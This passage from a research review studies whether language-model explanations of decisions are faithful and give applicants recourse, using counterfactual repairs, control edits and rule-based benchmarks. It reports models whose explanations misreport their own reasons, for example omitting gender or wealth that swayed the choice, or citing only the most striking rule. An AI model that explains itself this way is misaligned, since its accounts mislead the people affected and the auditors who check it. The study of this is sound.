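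Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether raising a feature will help. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest rate of correct answers across all models where raising the feature helps, and its specificity be the lowest rate across all models where it hurts. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that is right at least 90% of the time in one group can thus guarantee at most 10% accuracy in the other. Someone could do as well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "it helps" 90% of the time.

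This is a worst case over all possible models, and models trained in practice might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

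Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the input and run the model again, many times. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models that react to a small change, with no false alarms. This supports the basic idea of the recourse test, which is to observe the model's response instead of inferring it from an explanation. But a single resubmission is only one run, so it covers little of the model's behavior.

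Both theorems are about numbers or directions that a separate method computes for a model. They don't show that a language model's written explanation of its own decision must fail in the same way.

### Flips from meaningless changes

Observing the response directly also has a weakness, because a model can change its decision for bad reasons. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are images with changes too small for people to notice. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a lending example in which an applicant claims to have two more pets than she has and gets the loan.

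A program can find counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples with the same search, since both are small changes that produce a different output. Suppose a model's score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weight of each feature, and it approves at zero. The shortest step from a refused case x to the threshold is

−f(x) w / ‖w‖².

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) proves that Wachter and colleagues' method and two well-known adversarial attacks all produce this step under suitable settings.

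Browne and Swift (2020) conclude in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that counterfactuals explain more only when their features mean something to people, such as salary rather than a single pixel. Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that an adversarial example must cause the model to make a mistake, so a model that was never wrong would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

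A stated reason can pass a recourse test even if the second decision was a mistake. If the lender's model had rejected the applicant for having too few pets and the letter had said so, adding pets would have reversed the decision, and the reason would have been faithful even though the model was a poor one. The greater danger is that a tester edits one fact and the model reacts to something else about the edit, such as a combination of values unlike any in its training data.

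Freiesleben argues that this is more likely with images than with forms. There are so many possible images that the nearest one with a different label is probably unlike those the model learned from. Forms have fewer features, and the relations between them are simpler. By the same reasoning, a language model that reads a written application is probably more prone to this than a scoring formula.

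Plausibility constraints are meant to restrict the search to realistic cases. (Here "plausible" describes the altered case, not how convincing an explanation sounds.) Some methods accept only cases that resemble many real ones. Others train a second model to generate realistic cases, then search among those. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) proposes that a path should connect each counterfactual to real data.

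These constraints can remove impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of account history, but they don't reliably exclude adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that one generator-based method solves the same problem as an attack using the same generator, if the method is allowed to change every feature. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* reports early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples also meet its path requirement.

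Strict constraints can also hide what a model does. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that counterfactuals should be faithful to the model first, and plausible only as far as the model has learned realistic patterns. For example, if a lender's model approved anyone who claimed to have nine pets, a filter for realistic applicants might prevent an auditor from discovering this.

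In a recourse test, the stated reason determines which fact to change, so the tester doesn't have to search for the smallest edit that works. Cutting debt payments from $1,500 to $900 is a large and meaningful change, so if the decision flips, that is less likely to be an accident than a flip after a change of a few cents. With written applications, the tester also has to choose the edit's wording, and the model may react to that. Rastogi's irrelevant sentence in the film experiment was a matched control, an edit of similar size and place that shows how often the model would have changed its decision anyway.

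## Experiments with written rules whose true reasons can be computed

When a decision comes from written rules about a few facts, a program can list every sufficient reason for a refusal. Researchers can then score thousands of explanations against that list.

Arunkumar V experimented with seven written rule systems. Three cover US benefits: food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, for example by deciding who may edit a shared document or which groups of software containers may run on a server. Each system uses five to ten facts, so even the largest has only 5,376 possible cases.

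In six of the seven systems, the reasons for a refusal rarely overlap. In at least 95% of these systems' refusals with two or more reasons, no single correct reason would give the applicant recourse if the request stayed the same. The seventh system is a set of rules for a code repository. Its reasons share a fact about the user's role, so acting on any one of them can work. Under the food-assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 possible refusals have two or more reasons. These figures count every combination of facts once, so they don't show how often real applicants face several reasons.

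### Scoring the explanations

Arunkumar V drew 60 refusals from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with only one, for a total of 420. Of the twenty language models tested, the smaller ones explained all 420 refusals and the larger ones explained only the 210 with several reasons. Each model saw the request, the decision and the rules, and in the basic version of the task it wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. With five answers to each prompt and several versions of the prompt, this produced 141,750 explanations.

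Another language model, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons. A program then checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal, which is called recourse validity.

The scores depend on this extraction step, so Arunkumar V checked it in two ways. A second model repeated the extraction on about 3,400 explanations, and its agreement with the first was 0.90 on one batch and 0.83 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the hand labels led to the same verdict on recourse as the automatic labels for 95% of them. In eight of the nine disagreements, the explanation passed under the automatic labels but failed under the hand labels, so the published scores may be slightly too high. One person's labels are limited evidence, but errors of this size could not produce the large differences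 reported below.

### Citing a true reason

The main question is whether an explanation that cites a true reason is more likely to give recourse. Arunkumar V answers it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

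For the 11 small open models, checking whether an explanation gave a true reason had an AUROC of 0.93 on refusals with one reason, but 0.49, about chance, on refusals with several. The code-repository rules, whose reasons share a fact, were again an exception, at 0.78. The hitting-set argument (Proposition 1) predicts this pattern from the rules alone.

Many of these explanations were correct but gave the applicant no recourse. Across all 20 models, 17,859 explanations of refusals with several reasons cited at least one reason in full. In 37% of them, changing the cited facts could not reverse the refusal. For one model, Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%. Explanations that cited exactly one complete reason gave recourse 49% of the time, about as often as those that cited no complete reason (48%). An explanation that cites only part of each of two reasons can still give recourse, because changing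 those parts can be enough to stop both reasons from applying.

The number of facts cited was much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.87 when Arunkumar V compared explanations of the same refusal. The choice of facts mattered too. A program that picked the same number of facts at random, from those that belonged to some reason, would have given recourse more often than any of the small models. This is probably because the models tended to cite several facts from one rule, while random picks were spread over several rules.

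A side experiment tested which reason a model gives when it gives only one. It used an invented gateway that blocks risky actions by AI agents, and the prompt said that the order of the rules had no meaning. Five open models tended to choose the same reason. Pairs of models agreed 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% expected by chance. They most often named a rule against sending data to unknown internet domains. Arunkumar V then moved that rule, and another against interns exporting financial data in bulk, to the middle of the list. The three models retested still named those two rules most often, though one now named the intern rule slightly more often than the other. The models seem to have favoured the most striking reason, so an applicant can be given a true reason because it is plausible, and not be told the others.

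### Differences between models

With the basic prompt, the five commercial models (three versions of Claude and two of GPT-6) gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and those with 8 to 21 billion from 23% to 70%. More capable models mostly did better, but not because they disclosed a true reason more often. Gemma-3-12B disclosed a true reason in 88% of its explanations and gave recourse in 23%, while Gemma-4-31B disclosed a true reason in 80% and gave recourse in 97%.

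Every group did worse as the number of reasons increased. The table shows the share of explanations that gave recourse and the average number of facts in the smallest change that would work.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models that reasoned first | Commercial models | Facts to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
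| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The third set in the table is four open models that wrote out their reasoning before explaining the refusal. This step raised the share of refusals with several reasons for which they gave recourse from 40%–77% to 89%–99%. The explanations cited less than one more fact on average, so extra length accounts for little of the gain. Arunkumar V did not read the reasoning, so it is unclear what the models did differently.

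Longer reasoning helped some models more than others in the hardest cases, which were refusals with four or more reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna each scored 76% on these. At high effort, Sonnet scored 93%, Luna 88% and Haiku 78%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 34 such refusals.

Adding a one-sentence instruction to give every rule behind the refusal also raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. But it made the small models' explanations longer, from an average of 3.3 cited facts to 4.6, and for ten of the 11 small models, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant. Two models that reasoned first and also received this instruction gave recourse in 97% to 98% of refusals with several reasons.

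Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, also dropped from 97% to 58% when its prompt left out the rules, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. Leaving out the rules had mixed effects on the small models, from a fall of 19 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to a rise of 29 for Gemma-3-12B, but they disclosed a true reason less often. A benefits agency that gives a language model only the application and the outcome should therefore expect more letters that miss the true reason. An agency that can compute the reasons could put them in the prompt, since three small models that received the full list of reasons gave recourse in 95% of cases on average.

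### Asking another model to check

A program can compute recourse only if someone has turned the rules into code. Having a second language model judge the explanation takes less work. Arunkumar V gave three judges the case, the rules and an explanation, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on whether the stated reasons were true and on whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved.

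On the question about truth, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or a 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62. On the question about the outcome, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The judges rated the same explanations both times, so the difference comes from the question. But without the computed answers, no one could have known that Qwen3.8-27B was a much worse judge than the other two.

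The judges also rated overall quality, and Luna's quality ratings predicted recourse nearly as well as its outcome ratings. This was partly because Luna had just answered the question about the outcome. When it rated quality in a separate call, the AUROC of its quality ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

### Following the advice as written

Making the changes that the explanation proposes is a stricter test than recourse validity. Arunkumar V ran this test on three small models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B), prompting them to tell the person exactly what would need to change.

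Between 81% and 86% of these models' explanations proposed a usable change, but making that change reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. The explanations had recourse validity in 25% to 34% of cases, no better than with the audit-log prompt, so asking for advice didn't make the models look for a change that would work. The advice worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation had recourse validity, and at most 2% of the time when it didn't. When an explanation had recourse validity but its advice failed, it cited facts that could have reversed the refusal but recommended the wrong change to them.

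Thirteen models also wrote explanations of any length addressed to the applicant. Following the advice worked for 8% to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model, while 37% to 95% had recourse validity. These results are less certain than the main ones because nobody has checked by hand how accurately the software read the proposed changes.

Six language models then acted as applicants. Each read an explanation of a refusal that had several separate reasons, then chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave only one of these reasons, the models chose a set of facts that could reverse the refusal in 1% to 4% of trials. When it listed every reason, they succeeded in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. Human applicants may behave differently, but the simulation shows how a reader can go wrong by assuming that one true reason is the only one.

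### Incomplete justifications

These experiments give the model a finished decision to explain, but in *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models apply written rules and reach the decision themselves. The tasks cover government policies, contracts, administrative regulations and the rules for basketball trades. In one example, a model correctly rejects an insurance claim but gives a missed deadline as the reason, overlooking a valid waiver of that deadline. The claim actually fails because the policy doesn't cover the loss.

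Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses and compared each model's written reasoning with a list of the grounds the decision requires. A complete justification contains a correct judgment on every required condition, supports each judgment with the right rule and evidence, and combines the judgments properly. On average, 40.2% of correct answers came with an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdicts matched the automatic labels 87% of the time.

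This standard is stricter than requiring a sufficient reason. If one failed condition is enough to decide the case, a justification that cites only that condition is logically sound, but it counts as incomplete if the reference list requires others. The standard also differs from recourse validity. Arunkumar V found that 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete. For example, the car-loan letter could cite only income, which both the debt test and the loan-size test use. A complete explanation may also give no recourse, as with the Pell Grant applicant who already has a degree.

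Instructions to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence helped much less here, reducing the share of incomplete justifications by only one or two percentage points. This may be because the original prompt already asked for rules and evidence. Another possible reason is that the most common fault was failing to support a judgment with the right rule, which asking for more reasons may not fix.

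Existing tools were also poor at spotting the gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested 15 language models as judges, along with three scoring models, and the best had an AUROC of 0.57 on correct answers. A scoring model they then trained on their own labels reached 0.69. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the judges, scored only 0.56, even though its instructions spelled out what completeness required. GPT-6 Luna's success at predicting outcomes therefore doesn't show that strong judges can find any missing reason, because Luna had the narrower task of working through one specific change under a short set of rules.

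Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to translate California's food-assistance rules into logic, and a solver to check whether an agency's stated reason is consistent with the law and the decision. In one case, the agency had stopped a person's benefits because their income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit, and the solver accepted the explanation. When the researchers reversed the decision but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and pointed to the income rule.

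Across 50 cases tested both ways, the solver gave the right verdict about 98% of the time. But the contradictions were obvious, and each decision rested on a single legal provision. The letter about the housing family's excess assets would presumably pass such a check, since the assets do justify the refusal and nothing in the letter conflicts with the law.

### When the model's own reason is known

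In all of these studies, the correct reasons come from rules outside the model. The results show how useful and complete an explanation is, but not whether a model accurately describes its own reasoning. This is true even of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the models made the decisions, because the explanations were compared with the rules and not with whatever led the model to its answer. A model could guess that an application fails and then find a rule that supports the guess.

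To test a model's account of its own decision in the same way, researchers have to know the real reason, which they can do by training the model to decide for that reason. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options by giving particular weights to their features, then asked the models what weights they used. The correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from general knowledge, so they had some access to their own preferences, but these correlations leave more than 70% of the variation in the fitted weights unexplained.

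*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests measures of faithfulness using models with planted reasons. For example, one copy of a model might be made to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only for the first copy, so a good measure of faithfulness should score it higher there than for the second.

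The experiments tested seven measures on two models and four kinds of question. Most of the measures involve altering a model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or adding mistakes, and checking whether the answer changes. None did reliably better than chance across all the tasks. The most consistent one, which involves rewording the explanation and checking that the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight trials.

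Some of the worst scores need careful interpretation, because a measure that gives only a pass or fail often gives both explanations the same mark, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. When they replaced one model's reasoning with dots on simple factual questions, the test identified the faithful explanation 0.8% of the time if they recorded only whether the answer changed, and 82.4% of the time if they recorded how much the answer's probability changed. A recourse test that records only approval or refusal has the same weakness, so the tester should also record the system's score if it gives one.

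The planted beliefs were also imperfect. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false facts in the model's prompt, then checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more natural for the model than the other one. For questions about analogies between cities and countries, this was true less than half the time, so the "known" reason may not have been the real one.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) instead used reasoning that people had already marked as faithful or unfaithful. They tested a common measure of faithfulness, which deletes each step and records how much the probability of the answer changes. Its AUROC was 0.35, so it tended to rank unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. Similarly, when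 a refusal has two sufficient reasons, removing one does not change the decision.

A language model judge did better, at 0.78. But the people who wrote the labels could not see inside the models either, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies to them. The judge may agree with them because both respond to how convincing the reasoning looks.

Different measures of faithfulness test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these measures, sufficiency, keeps only the cited facts and checks that the model still gives its answer. Another, comprehensiveness, is closer to the recourse test: it removes the cited facts and checks that the model's support for the answer falls.

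Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income and high debts, and also anyone with a short time in their job and no guarantor. An applicant has all four problems. A letter that cites income and debts gives one complete reason, so it does well on sufficiency, but an applicant who fixed both would still be refused for the other reason. A letter that cites income and the missing guarantor gives one part of each reason. Those two facts alone would not justify a refusal, but fixing both would get the applicant approved.

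Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. An applicant who wants the loan needs the second letter, while a court asking whether the lender had a lawful ground for refusal could rely on the first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning did not consistently improve its scores on others.

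## Experiments that repair the cited factor and ask the model again

Researchers can test a language model's account of its own decision by changing the fact the model named and asking again, as a refused applicant would. The main difficulty is that language models also change their answers after edits that should make no difference.

### Why a repair needs a control

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models rate the risk of a user's prompt from 1 to 5 and name the kinds of risk that most influenced the rating. They then edited the passage containing the first risk the model named. In the two models tested this way, substituting a different kind of risk changed the rating about 71% of the time. Substituting another passage with the same kind of risk still changed it 31% of the time, even though the stated reason still applied. Some of the new passages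 may have been more or less serious than the old ones, but a tester who counted every changed rating as a pass would clearly count too many.

A matched control edit measures this background rate. Suppose a language model screens job applications and tells 100 rejected applicants that their applications don't mention a certain qualification. A tester adds a sentence stating the qualification to each application and resubmits it, and the model accepts 40. The tester then takes the original applications and adds a sentence about a hobby, of the same length and in the same place. The model accepts 25 of these, including 18 that it also accepted with the qualification added.

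| | Hobby flips the decision | Hobby doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualification flips the decision** | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| **Qualification doesn't** | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The qualification itself accounts for only 15 percentage points of the 40% raw pass rate, because adding a sentence about a hobby would have flipped 25 of the 100 decisions. The raw rate therefore overstates how often the stated reason was right.

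To check whether 15 points could be luck, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the applications where the two edits had different results (the discordant pairs). Here there are 22 + 7 = 29. If the qualification mattered no more than the hobby, each of the 29 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 is

p = 2 × [C(29,0) + C(29,1) + … + C(29,7)] / 2²⁹ ≈ 0.008,

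where C(29,k) is the number of ways to choose k applications from 29. So the qualification probably did matter to some of the decisions, though with 100 cases the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points.

Suppose instead that the hobby had flipped 38 applications, 30 of which also flipped with the qualification. The discordant pairs would then be 10 and 8, with p about 0.81, so the raw pass rate would still be 40% but would give no evidence for the stated reason.

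Even the good result doesn't show which applicants received a true reason. Some of the 22 probably flipped by accident, as the 7 on the other side did. The 18 that flipped both times may have been borderline applications that almost any change would flip, including adding the qualification. In some of the 60 failures, the missing qualification may have been a real reason but not the only one (overdetermination).

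Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on editing inputs are unsuitable for language models, and a control edit addresses only some of their objections. A tester can handle randomness by submitting each version many times or by setting the model to always choose its most probable next word. The control edit is meant to account for sensitivity to wording. But an edit can also make a text unnatural enough that the model behaves oddly or refuses to answer, so the control has to be as unnatural as the repair. A model may also ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. For example, some models still give a sentiment for a review after researchers have deleted every word that expressed one.

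### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi's experiment, the source of the film example in the first section, follows this design closely. Its questions came from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset that requires combining facts about subjects such as people and films. Each question came with short profiles of four or six candidates. The model chose one, then described what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In a pilot, models gave such a reason for 20.8% of questions unprompted and 72.5% when asked, with almost no change in accuracy.

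Rastogi wrote the edits instead of leaving them to the model. Each edit added a sentence that either stated the missing fact or was irrelevant but of similar length. The sentence went into the profile of either the rival that the model had named or a candidate that it had not mentioned. Each question therefore had four edited versions, plus an unedited one to check for randomness. The models always output their most probable next word, and they repeated their original choice on the unedited version in all 1,264 cases.

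The first of three runs used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question, the second used three other models, and the third gave the first three models six candidates. The table shows the discordant pairs, meaning the questions where only one of two edits moved the choice to the edited candidate. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons.

| Edits compared | First run | Other models | Six candidates |
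|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, both at the named rival | 25 v. 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 v. 6 (p = 1.0) | 32 v. 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned candidate | 17 v. 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 v. 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 v. 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the named rival v. at the unmentioned candidate | 34 v. 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 v. 18 (p = 1.0) | 51 v. 25 (p = 0.035) |
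| Irrelevant sentence, at the named rival v. at the unmentioned candidate | 19 v. 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 v. 9 (p = 1.0) | 36 v. 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The best evidence that the stated reasons are faithful is the 25 to 7 result in the first run, an odds ratio of 3.57 with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. This result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The other two runs point in the same direction but are not significant after the correction, and the second run was too small to distinguish a weaker effect from chance.

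The effect was also small. The first run compared the two edits on about 380 questions, so the net gain of 18 switches was less than five percentage points. The stated reasons could still be true even though most rivals stayed rejected after the repair. If the question is which film's director died later, adding a director's date of death to a film's profile won't make that film the right answer if the date is too early. Rastogi could check whether the repaired candidate was correct for only 37 repairs. It was still wrong in 18 of them, and the model switched to it in only one of those.

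Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned candidate. If a model's choice really depended on a candidate having a date of death, adding one to an unmentioned candidate might also make the model more likely to choose it. In the first run, this comparison was not significant (p = 0.243 after correction). The 17 to 6 split is fairly similar to the 25 to 7 split at the named rival, so the result is weak evidence rather than evidence of no effect. With six candidates, the same comparison was significant, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B, without which p rises to 0.30.

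The clearest result was that, with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the named rival much more often than to the unmentioned candidate. The model did not have its earlier rejection as input when it answered again, so its own words did not cause the difference. The difference probably arose because the named rival was the model's second choice. Before any edit, the models gave that candidate about twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a smaller change could push it into first place. Rastogi could test this explanation properly on only one model, and the result was inconclusive. Whatever the explanation, a control edit in a different part of the file would have made the repairs look more effective than they were.

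The repair and control sentences also differed in more than the missing fact. In the film example, the irrelevant control sentence described the film as a season of a Chilean football league. The two kinds of sentence were not equally predictable to the models, and in the third of questions where predictability was closest, the first run's odds ratio fell to 2.00 (uncorrected p = 0.099). Part of the loss of significance comes from using fewer questions. The repair sentences more often mentioned a third candidate, which reduced the measured effect. The ratio rose when Rastogi left out the questions where this happened.

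A programming error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant instead of four if it had gone uncorrected. The program that read the models' answers sometimes recorded a rejected candidate as the model's choice. This happened in 17.1% of the answers that Rastogi could check. In the film example, the model kept its original choice after the irrelevant sentence and explained again why it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program counted this as a switch to *The Hole in the Wall*.

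Rastogi also made the model answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of each letter. In the film example, the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* rose from 0.055 to 0.079 after the repair, but it rose more after the irrelevant sentence, to 0.089. Across the experiment, the two measures of the model's preference agreed about the effect of content but often disagreed about the effect of place.

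### Factors that the model leaves out

A stated reason can influence a decision and still matter less than one the model didn't mention. To check for this, Pawar and colleagues tested the uncited factors as well as the cited ones. In addition to the risk ratings, they had models match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers, based on 18 facts about the client. The models ranked the three factors they said had influenced them most, chosen from a fixed list. The eight model settings were three Claude models, GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

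For a model M, a case x and a factor f, they calculated two scores from three resubmissions each:

- **Necessity:** the share of runs in which M gives a different decision when only f changes.
- **Sufficiency:** the share of runs in which M gives the same decision when f stays and the other changeable facts are removed.

| Average over eight settings | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
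| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The rankings contain information, since a random order would give a correlation of 0. But for the choice of adviser, the models left out a stronger factor more often than not, although the instructions told them to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether the factor alone would determine it.

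That last figure partly reflects the number of factors. Each client had 15 uncited facts, and the highest of 15 scores, each from only three runs, will often be high by chance. When Pawar and colleagues compared the three cited facts with the three strongest uncited ones, average necessity was almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.56. The prompts had at most four risks, which left at most one uncited. The necessity scores also include the background rate of meaningless flips. In a check on two models, a small change to the first-cited fact, such as moving an income to the next bracket, changed the choice of adviser 41% of the time.

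The omissions followed a pattern, however. In the risk ratings, the models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the score more. This resembles the preference for striking reasons that Arunkumar V found with written rules. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of adviser choices with an uncited factor of greater sufficiency fell from 76% to 40%, but the order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

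Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred what mattered to a model from its other choices. The models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. From thousands of choices, Freedman and Toni estimated a weight β for each attribute with the formula

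log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, and each d is the number of levels by which A is better on that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to a choice has the largest βd in favour of the chosen option. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.8, so safety matters more despite its lower weight.

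The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the models' stated reason matched the attribute with the largest contribution in the formula only 61.0% of the time. The mismatch rate was 42% when the top two contributions were nearly equal, compared with 11% when one was clearly larger.

In 314 cases where the stated attribute differed from the one inferred by the formula, Freedman and Toni tried deleting each. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the stated one changed it in 36.0%. Since both edits removed one line from the same table, each serves as a rough control for the other. The formula was usually the better guide to what influenced the choice, although many of the stated attributes may have had some influence too.

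This experiment also bears on Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency. Freedman and Toni showed each problem to the same model in a fresh session and had it score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The top attribute matched the formula 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason the model gave with its choice. So a model may give a correct reason from a general sense of what matters in such choices, without access to how it made this one. Similarly, in an experiment that Rastogi cites, researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest gave reasons for choosing it.

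The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a pass as proof that the model reported its own reasoning. It has less force against the claim that matters most to an applicant, which is about how the system responds to different applications. If a letter implies "with lower debts you would have been approved," a controlled repair tests that claim directly, however the model came to write it.

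### Changing a factor and reading the explanation

Repairs test only the reasons a model gives, so by themselves they can't reveal a reason it leaves out. To find one, a tester can change a detail of the case, see whether the decision changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions that detail.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate this with Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the tester adds the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

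Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). As Cheah and colleagues describe it, the test considers only insertions that change the decision and counts how many of them the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by mentioning every word in its input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also includes insertions that have little or no influence, and measures the correlation between how much an insertion changes the model's prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. A later yes-or-no version records whether the decision changes (I = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether the explanation mentions the insertion (M = 1 if so, 0 if not). The score is the correlation of I and M over many cases, so a model gains nothing by mentioning everything.

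Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored close to zero on this measure until Cheah and colleagues trained them with a reward for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the decision. After training, the best score was 0.66 on the question sets used in training and 0.69 on others. A different kind of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their decisions, but their explanations still tended to leave those insertions out. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the model can't detect the influence.

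In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit whole concepts, such as a candidate's age or gender, which is closer to changing the facts in a job or loan application than inserting single words is. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. In 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations usually cited skills and personal traits, and often age. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations never mentioned gender.

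For each concept, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers. The causal effect is the average distance between the model's answers before and after a change to the concept:

effect(C) = average over alternative values c′ of D( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) ).

Here x is the original question, P gives the probabilities of the possible answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The other number is how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question, so 1 is the best score and −1 the worst.

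One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited it. They always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. The score was −0.34. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, on the grounds that the evidence was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help. They suggest that its explanations hid a caution about social groups learned in safety training, which would mean that explanations can hide well-meant influences as well as prejudices.

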